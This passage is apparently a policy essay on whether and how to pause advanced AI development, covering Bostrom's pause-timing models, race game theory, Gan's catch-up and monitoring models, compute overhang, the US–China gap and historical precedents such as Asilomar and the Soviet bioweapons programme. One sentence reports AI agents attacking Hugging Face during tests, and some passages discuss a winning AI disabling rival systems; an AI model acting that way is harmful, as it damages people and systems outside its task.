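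### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would develop AGI quickly and then, if necessary, pause briefly before deploying it at full scale. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the finished system and use it to help them.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first few months after AGI exists, then at 25 per cent for a year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the risk stops falling quickly. It is then still about 26 per cent, but it is falling too slowly to justify waiting longer.

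In another scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by only 5 per cent a year until then. If people could build AGI immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule. But if the initial risk were 80 per cent, it would be better to let AGI arrive on time and then wait another 2.2 years before launching it.

These plans rely on assumed rates of progress. They also assume that an AGI is harmless until it is launched, since the model counts the risk from AI only at that point. This second assumption now looks doubtful, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during tests. If an AGI could do serious damage from inside a laboratory, racing to build one would itself be dangerous, and some of the delay would have to come before it was built.

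Bostrom also considers letting the results of safety tests determine the length of the pause. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and makes the launch slightly safer. In another, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly increases the risk. People do better on average in both cases, because they wait longer for systems that look dangerous and less for those that look safe. This works only if the developer is willing to delay the launch after a bad result.

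Fewer people would die during a long pause if medicine were better. If death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI existed, without anyone deploying it, the best pause in the first scenario would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. Someone who wants to slow AI therefore has a good reason to speed up medical research as well.

### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one that would have helped. If campaigners predicted disaster and none came, people might ignore their next warning. A pause would also leave society exposed for longer to misuse of existing AI, without a more advanced system to help defend against it.

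A temporary pause could also become permanent. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom thinks competition among several developers would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about it happening under an international body with wide discretion over timing.

He prefers what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. He concedes that even a failed campaign could increase funding for safety research. But he doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects are, so his list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. For example, legislators could set an expiry date to guard against an indefinite pause, and tie the start to test results to guard against a premature one.

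### Future generations

For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, the drawback of waiting is the yearly risk of about 0.1 per cent that Carlsmith assigned to other catastrophes. The same formula applies, with *m*₀ set to 0.1 per cent and *m*₁ to zero. If the initial AI risk is 50 per cent, it gives a wait of 39 years when *k* is 0.1 and 11 years when *k* is 0.5.

Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction. But safety research would probably not keep reducing that risk at the same rate for 39 years, so the best delay could be much shorter.

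Most people care about both their own lives and what comes after them. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the optimal wait before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Every wait in the paper's original table grew by at least four years.

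Commenters disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Another replied that birth rates are falling, and cited a survey in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. In the rerun, though, even a modest concern for future generations changes the best choice from rushing to delaying for years.

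### Consent and fairness

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculations mostly ignore what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but many people do refuse gambles that would lengthen their lives on average.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and a company that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, since requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Replying to a similar complaint on the forum, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that people can analyse the trade-offs without settling who should decide about AI. But then the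 comparison with surgery doesn't give a company the right to launch superintelligence, and it doesn't clearly give a government the right to make dying people wait if they would rather take the risk.

Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown advice that his calculations encourage, and dreads the paper's effect on policymakers. Bostrom states the paper's limits clearly enough, but a politician could easily remember the surgery and the 97 per cent and forget that the calculation leaves out future generations.

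Old and sick people have more to gain than others from an early launch, because they may not survive a long wait. Poor people tend to have fewer years left and worse lives, so they have less to lose if the launch goes badly. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

His argument depends on everyone sharing the benefits. Suppose only one person in ten received the treatment, while the rest still had 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so a risk of up to 77 per cent would be acceptable under the formula. Yet nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years. One commenter on the forum feared something worse, that a few powerful people would use AI to dominate everyone else permanently. The model leaves out that possibility because its only outcomes are success and extinction.

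### Whether faster growth shortens the dangerous period

Economists have asked more broadly whether faster technological progress makes catastrophe more likely. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) models a society that becomes able to destroy itself before it is rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In the model, the risk first rises and then falls. Faster growth makes this "time of perils" more dangerous at first but ends it sooner, so humanity is more likely to survive in the long run.

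Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress reduces the time spent at each level of technology. This matters for what economists call state risk, which continues as long as technology stays at a given level (Goff, 2025). If nuclear weapons create a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk over 50 years is about 9.5 per cent. Reaching a safer level in 25 years would roughly halve it.

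Transition risk comes from inventing a new technology and disappears once the technology is established. Faster progress doesn't change this risk if people just run the same dangerous experiments sooner, but increases it if haste makes each experiment more dangerous. In that case, according to a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces from a later version of the paper, the safest rate of growth may be limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

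As a simple example, suppose a society takes *x* technological steps a year and faces a state risk of *s* a year. Each step lasts 1/*x* years, so it carries a state risk of *s*/*x*. If the danger of taking a step rises in proportion to speed, it adds *cx*, where *c* measures the danger of haste. The total risk per step, *s*/*x* + *cx*, is lowest when *x* is √(*s*/*c*). If *c* quadruples, the safest speed halves, but stopping altogether is never safest.

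In *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, James Pethokoukis concludes from this research that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. He argues that if safe AI takes ten steps to develop, people face less danger taking those steps in five years than in twenty. But this holds only if working four times as fast doesn't make each step much more dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result also concerns speeding up all technology equally, so it is not an argument against slowing AI while vaccines and software security improve. Becoming rich enough to afford safety also takes time, since an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would be only about 9 per cent richer after three years. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the original model, asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk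 over the next 20 to 100 years. AGI might make society rich much faster, but that wealth would come only after people had survived its arrival.

This research is a better argument against a long pause at a dangerous level of AI. If attackers can use existing models to cause a disaster, each extra year at that level adds state risk unless defences improve.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. As Faster, please! summarises his work, people who dislike risk should accept very little, even if AI would make them infinitely rich. This is because extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty. In a standard formula for someone who strongly dislikes risk, well-being rises as −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Going from 1 unit of consumption to 2 adds half a point, and going from 2 to infinity adds only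 another half.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result. When risk aversion is above a standard threshold, the best policy is to accept very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Jones makes an exception if AI helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the lives AI puts at risk. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on the hope of much longer lives, and very little on greater wealth.

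### Pausing under a risk ceiling

These models do not address how a regulator should time a pause when a developer has a limited lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, covers the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than the developer's lead. The model treats that lead as fixed and leaves out rivals' behavior.

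A useful pause has to start before the risk passes the ceiling, because later research can't undo danger that people have already faced. The current model must also be safe enough to keep running, since pausing development doesn't take it out of use. The pause must last long enough for safety research to keep the risk from more capable models below the ceiling, and it must end before the lead runs out.

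Gan bases the figures on the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The lead is 12 months, and the ceiling on risk is about 5 per cent a month across three companies. The risk would pass that ceiling after about 13 months. If a developer paused and moved its research computers to safety work, it would need 17.2 months to make the rest of development safe enough. Such a pause would outlast the lead no matter when it began.

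Under a more drastic plan, the developer would spend 12 months using all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power would quadruple meanwhile, so it could then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan would keep the risk below the ceiling if safety research were at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, it would cut the total chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent. Customers would receive no service for 30 months and would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

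Gan also compares early and late pauses. If early safety research remains useful for later models, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 15. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, but half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end, it is better to wait about nine months before pausing, but waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30 per cent to 27. Since three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, a developer that tried to wait for the best moment and misjudged it could add far more than three percentage points of risk.

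The whole plan depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If the research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep to both the ceiling and the deadline. If regulators could be sure that it was at least as productive as Gan assumes, they could keep to both with a plan under which customers lost less, only about 4 per cent of five years' services.

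## Models of racing, agreements and unilateral restraint

Gan's risk-ceiling model leaves out rivals, which many opponents of slowing consider the central problem because they expect China to take the lead if the United States holds back. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese company Alibaba, set out a road map towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The next month a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Wu's plans and warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

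The objection assumes that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and that any country that paused would soon fall behind. Researchers have modeled both assumptions.

### Which beliefs make racing rational

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of *C*. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that pauses to make its system safe has none. But racing improves the odds of winning. With moderate uncertainty about the technology, a state that races against an equally capable but paused rival wins 68 per cent of the time instead of 50.

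A state's expected payoff is

*P* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Here *P* is its chance of winning, and *s* is its chance of keeping control if it wins (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races). The rival's chance of keeping control is *r*.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and a disaster is half as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 0.5). A state that races while its rival pauses has an expected payoff of 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 0.5), or about 0.53. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row.

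| *C* = 0.5 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Race | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Each state does better by racing whether the other races or pauses, so both race and get 0.35 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game people usually have in mind when they say a pause is impossible.

Now suppose that a disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

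| *C* = 5 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.07 | −0.33 |

Pausing now leaves a state better off whether its rival pauses or races. A selfish state would pause even if its rival raced, because racing too would only make a disaster more likely.

Between these extremes, each state wants to do whatever the other does. If *C* is 1.5 and its rival pauses, a state gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.42 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 0.17 by pausing and 0.20 by racing. A pause would last if both sides trusted each other, and a race would last if they didn't. By the same formula, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when *C* reaches about 0.76, and pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does when *C* passes about 2.2.

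Anyone who thinks that uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone would presumably set *C* well above 2.2. But a government also has to accept the estimate that racing carries a 15 per cent risk, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. If a government thought the risk was only 5 per cent and racing gained just as much speed, the two thresholds would rise to about 4.3 and 9.6.

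The thresholds also depend on how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the loser could expect 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the thresholds would fall to about 0.2 and 1.2. If it could expect half, a mutual pause would be stable even if a disaster were no worse than total defeat.

Unequal rivals have different incentives. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved the same way. It should pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and racing mainly adds danger. The weaker state will race against it unless *C* is above about 2.1. In this model the leader has less reason to race than its rival, which counts against the argument that the United States should race because it is ahead.

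The model makes pausing look better than it probably is, because in it a pause removes all risk and a paused state can still win. It also treats the race as a single choice that ends when somebody builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive the risk, citing safety summits and new safety institutes, but most of their examples come from 2023 and 2024. American policy has since moved the other way in some respects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how President Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership.

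Abiri thinks governments overestimate the prize, because AI spreads too fast for anyone to keep a lead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Supporters of racing can reply that even a lead of a few months would be enough if the first superintelligence let its owner disable every rival. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three other things an American national project would have to do: keep its AI under control, avoid a war with countries that felt threatened, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. If it failed at any of these, winning the race would be worth less than 1.

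### How long a leader can pause alone

A country with a lead may be able to stop for a while without losing it. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) estimated that the United States was about four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), so Chinese companies would soon have less to copy if American progress stopped.

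*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) turns this into a formula for catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stand still before the follower reached its level. If the follower's own research adds *a* points of ability per month, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap per month, the follower closes an initial gap of *G* points in ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

For example, suppose a follower is 29.5 points behind the leader. Each month it gains 1 point from its own research and copies 13.2 per cent of the remaining gap. It starts by gaining 4.9 points a month, so it is six months behind a leader moving at that speed. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it copies less as the gap closes.

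Gan's full model adds this follower to the 18-month development period in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, now called the takeoff period. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying, and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The leader's computing power doubles every six months. A country that pauses stops improving its AI and moves its computers to safety research.

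| Policy | Chance of catastrophe, 18-month takeoff | Chance of catastrophe, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Only the leader pauses, for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

These percentages follow from Gan's inputs, the most important of which nobody has measured. The 75 per cent risk of developing AI at full speed without a rival, and the figure that determines how much safety research helps, come from a purely illustrative example in *How to pace the US frontier*. Doubling the takeoff period nearly quadruples the risk that remains after a two-year mutual pause. The policies rank in the same order in both columns, but their exact benefits are uncertain.

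If both countries paused for only 12 months, the risk in the 18-month case would be 27 per cent, barely lower than the 29 per cent the leader could achieve by pausing alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, because the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake.

The low percentages also assume that all danger ends when one country finishes, for instance because the winner uses its AI to stop the loser's. Without that assumption, the risk is 99 per cent if both race, 94 per cent if only the leader pauses, and 79 per cent after a two-year mutual pause. China is unlikely to be reassured if its safety depends on American AI shutting down Chinese AI. A leader could reduce the risk more peacefully by sharing what it learns about safety. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk when only the leader pauses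 would fall from 94 to 47 per cent.

Some domestic rules increase the total risk when a rival keeps racing. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent when the follower is left out, but raises the total risk from 80 to 97 per cent when the follower is included. Making companies use older models for AI research raises the total to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most at the end of the takeoff period, so the follower catches up just when both countries' systems are most dangerous. Spreading the delay out works better. The total risk falls to 41 per cent if the leader devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to making AI more capable and 25 per cent to safety throughout the period.

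The AI Futures Project would rather put most of the delay near the end, when better models can help with safety research. It would also let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them. Gan's result is a strong reason to include that exception in any rule that slows the leader late in the race.

### Why an agreement weakens over time

A mutual pause keeps the gap in ability fixed, but it doesn't stop companies from installing more chips. In Gan's model, two years of growth multiply each country's computing power by 16 and the speed of its own research by four. If the follower began cheating in month 24, it would catch up with the paused leader in 5.74 months, compared with 12 months if it had cheated from the start. The time roughly halves instead of falling to a quarter because extra chips don't speed up copying.

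The leader therefore has less and less time to notice cheating and respond. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret programme would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year into it, when the follower could catch up in 8.6 months.

Better monitoring can make up for the lost time, but it costs more. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it complies while the other cheats. Without inspections, this is another prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat in time, and being caught leads back to a race, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*. Once *q* reaches about 32 per cent, this is no higher than the 2.5 from complying.

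Each country values cooperation 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Enough monitoring costs about 0.86 at the start of the pause but 1.80 by month 24, because inspectors then have less than half the time to achieve the same 32 per cent. The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
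|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Gan invented the payoffs, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. But the dates suggest how an ambitious agreement could fail. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026, would have the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. An agreement that let chips accumulate for five years would need cheaper inspections or some other way to keep cheating slow.

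Danger has a more complicated effect in Gan's model than in Roussel and colleagues'. With the risks from Gan's own simulation in place of the invented ones, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating with a race that dangerous, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. After about six months of safety research, a race is less dangerous and the leader's threat to restart becomes believable. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the countries stop paying for inspections almost immediately.

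The model may overstate what the follower could gain by cheating. It treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, but in Gan's main example the leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy and progresses much more slowly. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack.

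Gan also assumes that the follower can secretly run its whole programme. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each side under Plan A could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips were in places it could inspect. A secret project using the remainder would take much longer to catch up.

### Whether a pause would end in a sudden jump

The growing stock of chips also creates the compute overhang that Carlsmith warned about, because developers could train much larger models as soon as a pause ended. By Gan's formulas, a two-year pause would shorten the takeoff that follows from 18 months to about six and a half. The most advanced AI would then arrive in month 30.5 instead of month 18, a delay of about one year.

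In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts points out that how quickly a company catches up after a pause also affects how much of its lead it loses. If the company soon gets to where it would have been without the pause, the pause creates an overhang, but the company loses little of its lead. If it resumes at its old speed, there is no sudden jump, but it loses as many months as it waited. Critics of a pause by one country therefore can't assume that it would cause both a sudden jump and a large loss of lead.

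A faster takeoff may be no more dangerous overall, because safety researchers will have had two more years to work and the world will spend less time with each dangerous generation of models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that the risk from training new models rises in proportion to the speed of development. If risk rises faster than speed, perhaps because people have no time to test one model before starting the next, catching up could add risk.

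*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a 2023 forum post, looked for precedents and found none. This is weak evidence against overhang, since people have rarely paused a technology while its main ingredient kept getting cheaper. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause would discourage investment in chips, research and staff, which would reduce the overhang. That effect depends on what the pause allows. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could use their computers to serve customers during a halt, and those customers would keep paying for chips.

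Governments could instead include chips and algorithms in the pause. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips and bans on some lines of algorithmic research. A moratorium on chips would limit the overhang and keep the agreement strong for longer, because catch-up time shrinks only while computing power grows.

Restricting algorithms is harder than restricting computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing power past discoveries had needed, and concluded that limits on computing power alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. To do that, governments would have to restrict the research itself, and the proposal for a halt includes monitoring researchers and their computers. Many people who would accept inspections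 of data centres would object to such monitoring. Opponents can also fairly say that a ban on new chips would hold back medical and safety research.

*We're not ready* raises the concern that a campaign for a full pause would lead to a pause on large training runs only. That might be the worst combination, with developers still free to improve algorithms, refine existing models and buy more hardware in the meantime.

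One of Plan A's creators takes the overhang seriously but would still let countries build chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that extra computing power lets developers use safer, less efficient methods. The extra chips become dangerous if the agreement collapses, and the plan's creators think there is about a 50 per cent chance of at least a partial collapse within ten years. They would therefore put America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Each country could destroy its own chips before the other seized them, and both would fall back on smaller agreed stocks. Neither government seems likely to accept this soon. But the proposal shows that even committed advocates of slowing think a badly designed pause could leave the world worse off.

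### How far behind China is

All of these calculations depend on the size of the American lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows until a better open-weight model is released.

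Other measures mostly give a longer gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so those scores may make followers look closer than they are.

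These studies compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly measures the gap between China and the United States. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The American lead inside the laboratories could therefore be longer than three months, and Chinese laboratories could also be further along than what they have published.

Whether the lead is three months or six matters a great deal in Gan's model. By his simple formula, a follower that gets about 80 per cent of its progress from copying takes twice the length of the lead to catch up. With a six-month lead, the leader could pause alone for a year. With a three-month lead, it could pause for only about six months. At Gan's monitoring cost, an agreement works only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so with the shorter lead it would fail from the start, though a lower monitoring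 cost could make it viable.

How much China copies is just as uncertain. Gan derives the figure of 81 per cent from the model's other assumptions rather than measuring it. If copying accounted for only 41 per cent of the follower's progress, a six-month lead would give 7.6 months of catch-up time instead of 12.

The United States could lengthen its lead without slowing its own companies. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds 2.9 months to the time it needs to catch up. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for controls on chip exports, adds 1.3 months. Better protection of models and algorithms therefore looks more promising than tighter chip controls, although Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost. The AI Futures Project says American companies can't yet protect their models from determined foreign spies, so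 if they race ahead before fixing this, China may get the results soon afterwards.

Export controls also depend on diplomacy. When Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in October 2025, they left the controls on AI chips in place (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025, *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*). Within days Trump signalled that he would allow some sales to China, then changed his mind.

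China may be less intent on building AGI than the objection assumes. Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He described national programmes, including the 2017 AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, for using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government services. If that is right, a pause limited to the most capable systems would disrupt China's plans relatively little, and its leaders' preferences may be closer to those in the game where each side will pause if the other does. But Chan was interpreting Chinese policy for an American audience, and Alibaba's plans show that at least one large Chinese company wants superintelligence. China's goals could also change if its leaders came to think superintelligence was close, so the United States could not rely on published plans instead of inspections.

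## Past attempts to slow or steer a technology

The argument for slowing AI assumes that slowing is feasible, which we can roughly test against history. Scientists and governments have held back some technologies for decades and failed completely with others. The outcome depended largely on how profitable the technology was, how many people could build it, how visible violations were, and whether the military had to comply.

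### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Some feared that bacteria carrying it might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the danger. *Trust in Science* explains that one kind put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours.

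Many scientists protested the pause in recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, over some objections, to resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued the rules in July 1976. The riskiest experiments required airlocks and protective clothing. Some also required a strain of bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The rules therefore slowed biologists down and also encouraged them to use a protective tool.

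The harm feared from recombinant DNA research never appeared. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, concluded that the scientists who had seen no danger were right, since researchers had carried out millions of experiments without incident. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated. Berg and Singer, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, thought this caution had also spared biologists a restrictive national law. Asilomar is good evidence that a short pause can do little harm, but not that a pause prevents disaster.

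Scientists complied partly because the NIH could withdraw their money. Private companies followed the rules voluntarily, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. In July 2026 the American government again used its funding to restrict research, this time research that could make pathogens more dangerous. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. But stopping such work at every American organisation would take further legislation, according to a footnote in the policy itself, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). Some experts told Infection Control Today (2026) that limiting carefully regulated research could itself harm public health.

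### The secret Soviet programme

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the Asilomar conference that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then ruled the subject out of discussion. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that one working group asked for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, and that the organisers left this request out of the final statement. A month after the conference, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, came into force. In *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*, Jacobsen (2026) recounts that Baltimore later admitted he and his colleagues had believed "somewhat naively" that everyone would keep to the convention.

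President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, but over roughly the next two years Soviet leaders decided to build a much more advanced one around genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Part of it, code-named Ferment, aimed to create better weapons against people, and another part targeted crops and livestock. Soviet biologists had encouraged the idea because military backing was a way to bring genetic engineering into their neglected field.

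The programme's supposedly civilian branch eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

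The Biological Weapons Convention applied to the Soviet military, which evaded it through secrecy. The convention now has 188 member states but no system for verifying compliance. It may still have done some good, since there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's first 50 years. But a rule that covers only openly published research, or that relies on governments to report on themselves, can fail to restrain the most dangerous work.

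In the late 1960s, the United States spread false hints that it had a secret biological weapons programme, according to a book summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. This deception may have made things worse by strengthening a Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped. A country that gives up a weapon therefore has a reason of its own to let rivals check that it has done so.

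### Nuclear weapons

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not, even though few technologies offer a government more military power. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, five nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

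Sandberg notes that governments could not keep the basic science secret. They had more success restricting raw materials and key components, because a bomb takes serious engineering as well as knowledge. He gives more credit to political pressure than to the law.

Governments also limited nuclear tests, but at first only those that outsiders could easily detect. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the design of new weapons. A rule that covers only the easily detected work on a technology can push developers toward work that is harder to detect.

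### Cloning and editing human embryos

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal, and most countries later banned cloning people. Sandberg thinks the bans worked simply because very few people wanted human cloning.

Germline editing, which changes the DNA a child will pass on to later generations, has more obvious uses. Grace lists it among valuable technologies that countries barely pursue, even though they have no explicit agreement to abstain and it might make them more competitive. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The ban did not prevent the experiment, which outsiders learned of only after the births, but the punishment probably discouraged imitators.

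Governments gave up little in the short run by showing this restraint. Any competitive advantage from edited children would take about 20 years to appear, while a company with a better AI model can sell it immediately. The medical benefits were also uncertain. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that there were technical reasons to doubt such changes would be of much use.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

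Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape immune systems, most antibiotics, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. It could then cause fatal infections in many species at once. They urged that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

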